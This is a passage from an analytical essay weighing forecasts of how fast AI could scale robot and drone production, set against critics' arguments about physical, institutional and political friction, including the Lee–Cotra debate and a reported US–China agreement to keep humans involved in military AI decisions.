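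Davidson and Hadshar then estimated a year or so. They credit Binder and one other person with suggesting one of their two methods, which compares the value of factories with their yearly output. Binder's own series followed in 2026. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder thanks Davidson for comments and supports the result by describing it as "in line with" Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, which Binder had helped to shape.

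All three may also have drawn on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview that covers "robot doublings". *AI 2027* links to the interview for the idea of AI directing workers through phones and glasses, and Binder cites Shulman as an example of someone who expects radical growth. This shows that the forecasters were reading and talking to the same people, though it doesn't prove that any of them took the one-year figure from the interview.

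Readers can also easily count one calculation several times. Forethought's interview with Binder, published in July 2026, and Binder's article that August both repeat an earlier estimate.

The figure could still be right despite the shared history. Binder's calculation tests Davidson and Hadshar's because it includes the mines, power stations and other suppliers that their ratio leaves out. It could easily have given five years instead of one. The estimate from car factories is much cruder, but it uses weight instead of money, so an error in the economic statistics would not affect it.

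Davidson and Hadshar's ratio and Binder's model both rely on American figures for the value of industrial capital, so an error in those figures would affect both. If replacing that capital cost twice as much as the figures suggest, both doubling times would roughly double. Both also assume full automation, and their headline estimates assume that nearly all output goes into further growth.

Estimates from people who reached the figure separately would be better evidence of independence. Binder lists a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson among the estimates that agree, and it is too old to have been based on the others. Denain and Rivière calculate from past demand shocks that production of established kinds of robot could double every 10 to 16 months, but this is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could copy itself.

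The agreement is therefore stronger evidence than a single estimate but much weaker than three independent ones. It also concerns growth after full automation, which in *AI 2027* comes later than robot production first reaching a million a month.

### Where the forecasters really disagree

Once definitions are matched, the forecasts disagree most about how much faster physical work can go under better management. If production kept growing at the rates Denain and Rivière take from past wars, human managers would need just over three to nearly four years to reach a million humanoids a month. *AI 2027* allows one year to reach a million robots of all kinds a month. If those were all humanoids, a superintelligence would have to make the whole process three to four times as fast.

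That is less than the fivefold speed-up the AI 2027 team guesses for converting factories, and within the two- to fourfold gain in output that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI management. But the speed-up would have to include gear makers as well as assembly plants.

They also disagree about how much an AI could avoid these limits through invention. Binder, like Denain and Rivière, mostly assumes existing technology, while *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner expect much better designs. If production methods change but there are no major inventions, Binder's central estimate for the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Binder and *AI 2027* may therefore disagree less than their dates suggest.

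The supply of gears would be an early test of both disagreements. If AI managers could double the supply every few months, or AI designers could make a useful robot that needed almost no gears, the dates in *AI 2027* would become much more plausible. Either result could appear well before factories made a million robots a month.

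## The critics: physical and institutional friction

Timothy B. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is the clearest number any critic of a fast buildout has offered. It comes from his debate with Cotra over when AI could do without people altogether, with machines still running the mines, power plants and chip factories and building more of themselves if every human died. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

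A government that wants a robot army doesn't need to go that far, because it can still rely on its people. But Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years covers an earlier step, from a fully capable humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap robots. If he is right about that step, most of the forecast timelines are too short.

### From a prototype to a million robots

Lee's evidence comes from companies whose machines already worked. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunches at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. The hardware needed no breakthrough, and Lee can't say exactly why the robots haven't spread further. He suspects that they took a lot of work to make reliable,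 needed people to maintain them, and earned too little. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also has working technology but still needs years to build cars and win approval from regulators.

Cotra replied that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, and that these robots are not very useful mainly because they have bad "brains". If AI fixed that, the existing robots and the factories that make them would immediately become valuable.

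The growth rate implied by Lee's forecast depends on how many robots a year factories are making when the forecast period begins. The table assumes steady doubling from either the 200,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière expect at the end of 2027 or the 1,000 a year in Cotra's example.

| Lee's forecast | Robots a year at the start | Doubling time needed | First million made after |
|---|---|---|---|
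| 100 million in 10 years | 200,000 | 15 months | 2.4 years |
| A billion in 20 years | 200,000 | 22 months | 2.8 years |
| 100 million in 10 years | 1,000 | 7 months | 6 years |
| A billion in 20 years | 1,000 | 12 months | 10 years |

Lee's forecast is not especially pessimistic if production starts at 200,000 robots a year. Output would double every 15 to 22 months, slightly faster than it did for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars when demand was high. The first million robots, already a large force, would be built in under three years. The forecast is still much slower than the race ending of *AI 2027*, because output would take seven to eleven years to reach a million robots a month instead of one year.

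If current robot bodies are not good enough and production has to restart with a new design, building even a million robots would take six to ten years. A military forecast therefore depends on whether Cotra is right about the current bodies.

The Starship example is weak evidence about how fast a company could expand in an emergency. Demand for sidewalk robots was not urgent, and a business with thin margins has little reason to expand as fast as it physically can. Ukraine's drone workshops faced urgent demand and grew much faster. Waymo is a better comparison because money was not its main problem.

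### Hands, repairs and the last one percent

Lee doubts that today's robot bodies are good enough. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard. Human hands have a great many touch sensors that help them do this. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

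Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may not have sensors that could record the data a robot would need to learn touch. She also gave the usual answer, that self-driving cars make up for poor eyesight with radar and laser scanners, so robots might find some substitute for human touch. Cotra asked whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which should fall as production grows, but if not, someone still has to invent the hand.

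Tesla's problems with hands support Lee so far. But Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

That rise may have begun. Counterpoint's count for the first nine months of 2026 is more than twice its total for all of 2025. But Lee was also watching cost and ease of repair. Most of the new robots went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, so they don't yet show that humanoids can do ordinary jobs reliably.

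Reliability is harder to forecast than production. Lee said that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that people who tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99% couldn't do it well.

How much this matters depends on how much damage a failure does. Suppose a million robots each do one task a minute and succeed 99% of the time. Then 10,000 fail every minute. If a person takes five minutes to sort out each failure, 50,000 people have to be on duty at any moment, or roughly 200,000 in shifts. At 99.99%, 500 on duty would be enough. A government at war could find 200,000 people, so it could use robots that are far too unreliable for a world without humans, though not for jobs in which one mistake in a hundred destroys a furnace or kills a friendly soldier.

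Lee expects this kind of mixture to last. For most jobs, a simple machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid can, if a person carries the parts over. He thinks an AI-run society would still need tens of millions of people, because they have to be where the work is. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be at the mine. This is a strong argument against the idea that machines could survive without us, but it does little to rule out a robot army, since a large country already has tens of millions of workers.

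### Routes without humanoids

Cotra's other replies don't depend on humanoid robots. One is that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces, as *AI 2027* and Forethought also expect. Lee agreed that this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, but doubted whether people would put up with being directed this way.

Cotra also thought a superintelligence in a data centre might skip ordinary robots and instead direct people and machines in a biology laboratory to make small, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Lee didn't rule this out but thought it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compared it to flight, where we have aeroplanes but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch.

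Neither of them had an estimate of how difficult such devices would be to develop, and Denain and Ho complain that almost nobody has tried to make one. If the devices turned out to be easy to develop, Lee's figure of 10 to 20 years would be irrelevant. Until someone estimates the difficulty, this possibility is more a reason for wider uncertainty than for expecting a robot force sooner.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

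Lee's other physical objection concerns tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have but haven't written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He reasoned that thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

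Cotra answered that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because replacing such workers is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do the job badly at first and improve by experimenting. Lee was unsure how profitable replacing them would be. He suspected that chip makers had already automated most of the routine work and kept people mainly to fix broken machines, so automating the rest might not make a factory run much faster. Collier pointed out that efforts to make more chips in America keep running into a shortage of trained people. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from making more chips overall, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC isn't raising production fast enough to meet the demand AI will create.

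Lee's thought experiment exaggerates the problem for a buildout, because the workers would still be there. An AI could watch them, question them and pass what it learned to every other plant. But the problem would arise if a war cut a country off from its suppliers, since the people who know how to make the best gears and chips may live in enemy territory. It would also arise if gear makers grew very fast. If they grew 30-fold, as Denain and Rivière think possible, the share of experienced workers relative to the size of the industry would fall to a thirtieth of what it was. AI could supply the missing expertise only as fast as it could run trial batches and learn from the scrap.

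None of the forecasts estimates how long this would take. *AI 2027* comes closest by assuming that an AI on every worker's phone can explain the job.

### Why electricity took forty years

The best-known argument that institutions will slow AI's impact is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades even if AI improves very quickly.

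They separate four steps that forecasters often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations then change their structure, rules and habits to get the full benefit. Better AI speeds up the first step most, while the later steps depend on how quickly people and institutions can change.

Electrification is their main historical example. Nearly 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station and a visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from simply installing electric motors. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. They had to find out by experiment what worked.

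Narayanan and Kapoor also give recent examples. Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was no help in spotting sepsis before the doctor did. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That last figure is more than two years old and probably far too low now, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

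The AI Futures Project replies that such limits won't matter once AI starts improving itself, which the group expects within 2 to 10 years. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the limits lie outside the AI, so improving its design can't remove them. In a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in their newsletter of the same name, they give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

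I don't think either side's general principle settles the matter for weapons.

Electrification took forty years mostly because the owners of existing factories had to be persuaded to rebuild them, one at a time and at their own expense. A government that builds new robot factories can design them around robots from the start. In the Second World War, organisations with money and a clear order to change brought new American aircraft plants to full production in an average of 31 months, including the time spent working out how to mass-produce aeroplanes.

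Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. Anyone who cites the essay against forecasts of robot armies is using it outside its stated scope. Their comparison with nuclear technology lends some support to those forecasts. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, where an accident would mostly hurt the country that had it and public opposition held the industry back.

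Military organisations can still be very slow. Air traffic control resembles weapons buying in some ways, since a government runs both and no competitor can take the customers. The Marines' first request for MRAPs failed, but the same organisation moved quickly once the Defense Secretary made the vehicles his top priority. Institutional friction in the military seems to depend heavily on whether a senior leader has decided to override it, so it is hard to express as a fixed number of years.

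### Bottlenecks that governments can change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a new research organisation to study these bottlenecks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. Some people assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, so they never study the obstacles. Others identify an obstacle and stop there. For example, clinical trials may still take years even if AI designs a medicine in a day. Kapoor and colleagues think people should then ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps by replacing some with computer simulation or by reforming the regulator.

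The same question applies to weapons. A defence ministry could decide before superintelligence arrives which tests it would shorten, who could approve an order, and how inspectors would handle a hundred times as many deliveries. A country that had done this might save a year or more over one that started during a crisis. This makes Kapoor and colleagues' position more useful than a flat prediction of slowness, but also harder to test. They give a direction but no number, so almost any lag would be consistent with it.

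Narayanan and Kapoor have resisted giving dates on principle. When the AI 2027 team asks them about 2027, they answer that the world will look much like it did in 2025. When the team asks about 2035 or 2045, they say that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share the team's view of technology. That fairly describes their method, but a government deciding how long it has to respond needs at least a range.

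### Eight kinds of friction

Alberto Romero, writing in The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), argues that *AI 2027* passes too quickly over the gap between AI being able to do everything better than people and actually doing it. Romero finds the scenario's account of 2025 and 2026 mostly convincing and grants that AI might surpass people at every mental task in 2027. But once intelligence is plentiful, Romero argues, other obstacles that used to matter less become the bottlenecks.

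The essay lists eight kinds of friction: political, geopolitical, social, cultural, psychological, logistical, economic and bureaucratic. Leaders might panic and shut the project down, or fail to notice that anything had changed. Millions of people might protest about their jobs. Fifty-year-old workers might be unable to give up century-old procedures. Investors might lose patience if spending keeps rising but GDP doesn't. Authorising a superintelligence might also require more paperwork than people could complete on their own.

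*AI 2027* already includes some of this friction: protests, an unpopular AI company, slow drug approval and hesitant officials. But in its story these things hardly delay the factories. Romero never estimates how long they should delay them, and admits that some of the eight may not matter.

Several of these frictions could also speed up a weapons programme. A president who panics about national security may shut an AI project down, but may equally take it over and order drones. People who lose office jobs may protest or go to work in a robot factory. Romero guesses that China would stop before the United States did. If that guess is wrong, each country's fear of the other becomes a reason to build. Romero also thinks China has a very large lead in robotics, so friction that slowed only the United States would not delay the first robot army by much, but would make it Chinese instead of American.

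The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the scenario underestimates how long we have to prepare for general intelligence by "years if not decades". He describes it as a chain of unlikely steps. If any one failed, everything after it would be delayed. If eight independent steps each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of all eight would be about 4 in 100 billion.

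The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are only illustrative, and the steps are not independent because an AI good enough to automate research is also more likely to be good at controlling robots. Most of Marcus's doubts concern AI progress, where events have gone against him. Lifland and colleagues put real progress in November 2026 five months ahead of the scenario. His examples of companies' broken promises are more relevant to physical machines. He notes that companies promised driverless cars for everyone by 2017, and that when he wrote, the cars were running in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities.

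Marcus also questions whether car factories could readily switch to robots. Tesla has since converted lines at Fremont in less than six months, which answers part of the objection. But the new line was still making only a few percent of its planned output, so whether factories can make the switch "at scale" remains open.

### Who has to agree

A buildout also needs people's consent, which the forecasts mostly assume. Lee said he hoped people would refuse to live in a society where an AI made all the important decisions and told them what to do through an earpiece. *AI 2027* relies on millions of people accepting something close to that in return for high pay. This is fairly plausible for a job, since many warehouse workers already follow instructions from a headset or scanner all day. It is less plausible if workers come to believe that they are building their replacements, or that the AI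 giving the orders is dangerous. A strike at a few gear factories could delay the production of many robots.

Governments may also want limits on what the robots can do. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

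The agreement's practical effect depends on what "involved" means. If one commander can approve an operation by a million drones, the agreement causes almost no delay. If a person has to spend a minute approving each attack, a million attacks within an hour would require nearly 17,000 people, all with radio links that the enemy couldn't jam. An army would have to recruit and train those people and build the links before it could use its drones this way.

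Neither version limits how many robots a country can make. A factory could turn out drones that wait for human approval, and a software update could later remove the requirement. The agreement, as Bessent described it, therefore adds friction to using a robot army but hardly any to building one. It is still some evidence against the assumption in *AI 2027* that commanders will get over their discomfort, because two rivals have publicly discussed keeping people in charge while competing hard over chips.

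### What rivalry and war can remove

Forecasters' general answer to institutional objections is that countries drop their rules when they are afraid of losing. Scott Alexander gives the fullest version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten. He expects superintelligences to get the money, factories and government support they will need.

Money is the easiest obstacle to overcome. Investors would want a share in a superintelligence, and in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, so it could buy factories. A financial crash before AI had earned back its costs could interrupt the funding. But a frightened government can replace private investors, as the American government did when it paid for most of the aircraft plants in the Second World War.

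On government support, Alexander compares a country that automates fully and grows 50% a year with one that automates half-heartedly and grows 25%. He says that if China is also close to superintelligence, delaying by more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide".

On those numbers, the faster country's economy would be 20% ahead after one year, 44% after two and 73% after three. Hesitating for three years would leave a country far behind, but hesitating for one would not, so a government would have little reason to skip a six-month weapons trial just to keep up with a rival. Leaders might skip it anyway if they expected an attack or thought that a small lead in AI would be decisive.

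Rivalry without war doesn't automatically clear away regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American state legislatures introduced 700 bills on AI in 2024 alone and passed dozens, at a time when politicians talked constantly about a race with China. Those bills would not have stopped a drone factory, however. War has a stronger effect, as when the American government stopped car production soon after Pearl Harbor. Forecasters who rely on wartime powers should say when they expect the war, or a fear with the same effect, to begin.

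Special economic zones are supposed to get the same result in peacetime. Alexander imagines giving the AIs some land, perhaps in a desert, and letting them cover it with factories without following the usual rules. He accepts that the AIs would first need existing car plants in places like Detroit, with human workers, though a zone might cover a few city blocks.

Zones with their own rules are a good answer to objections about building permits and labour rules. China's fast factory construction suggests that Western factories, which take two years or more to build, could be built much faster. But a zone's rules apply only inside it. It would still need gears from outside suppliers and ore from mines, and a new power line may have to cross land that belongs to hundreds of people. A zone could generate its own power if it could get turbines or enough solar panels. A zone in a desert would also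 lack the nearby suppliers that help Chinese robot makers expand so quickly.

Alexander's last answer is that AI could change people's minds. Persuasion is a skill, and he sees no reason why the most persuasive human should be close to the limit of what is possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at getting someone to act against their own interests. They criticise one well-known set of tests because the subjects had nothing to lose in some of them and very little in others, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity.

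The forecasts don't depend much on AI being superhumanly persuasive. It isn't clearly against a president's interests to approve a drone factory during an arms race, or against a town's to accept one that brings well-paid jobs. Alexander himself says that the scenario would change little without superhuman persuasion. Officials who knew that an AI was extraordinarily persuasive might also trust its advice less.

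### A whole economy or one part of it

Many of the objections are about how technology spreads through a whole economy, but a military buildout needs only part of one. Hospitals, law firms and schools can keep working as they do now while a few companies make drones for one customer, the military. This weakens any argument based on how long the average firm takes to change.

Limiting the change to a few companies doesn't remove the problem, because those companies depend on thousands of others. The MRAP programme needed only one determined buyer and a handful of vehicle makers, but limited supplies of armour steel and tyres still delayed it. Even a small part of the economy includes many organisations that have to change at about the same time.

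The table shows which critics give a time and how far each objection applies to a military buildout.

| Objection | Critic | Time given | Applies to a military buildout? | In the forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots multiply slowly | Lee | 10–20 years to at least 100 million | Partly, since a first force can be much smaller | Yes, as a doubling time |
| Robots break and need people | Lee | None | Yes, but a country at war can supply the people | Barely |
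| Factory knowledge is unwritten | Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor | Possibly decades to restart chip plants without their staff | Yes, especially if war cuts off suppliers | No |
| Organisations change slowly | Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Partly, and they exclude military AI | Mostly assumed away |
| Human and organisational change sets the pace | Kapoor and colleagues | None | Yes, until leaders force reforms | Mostly assumed away |
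| Politics and bureaucracy | Romero | None | Yes, though some of it could speed weapons up | *AI 2027* mentions it |
| Too many unlikely steps | Marcus | "Years if not decades" | Mostly about AI, partly about factories | Partly |

The objections weaken a forecast most where they contradict one of its stated assumptions. *AI 2027* assumes that suppliers can change products as quickly as assembly plants can, and tacit knowledge is a good reason to doubt this. Davidson and Hadshar assume robots that can do any physical task a person can, which Lee thinks will take longest to achieve. Binder's model has a planner who never has to persuade anyone, so every institutional objection would lengthen its timetable. The objections affect Denain and Rivière's forecast least, because it already assumes ordinary human managers and allows time to build factories, though it too starts with a working robot.

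Kokotajlo's record gives some support to the institutional critics. His 2021 scenario is famous for anticipating the technology, but AI as Normal Technology points out that its predictions about AI's effects on society were not even in the right direction overall, and that he has conceded this. A robot buildout depends on how voters, generals and rival governments react as well as on what the AI can do. Misjudging those reactions could make the forecast too slow as easily as too fast, since a frightened government might build sooner than expected.
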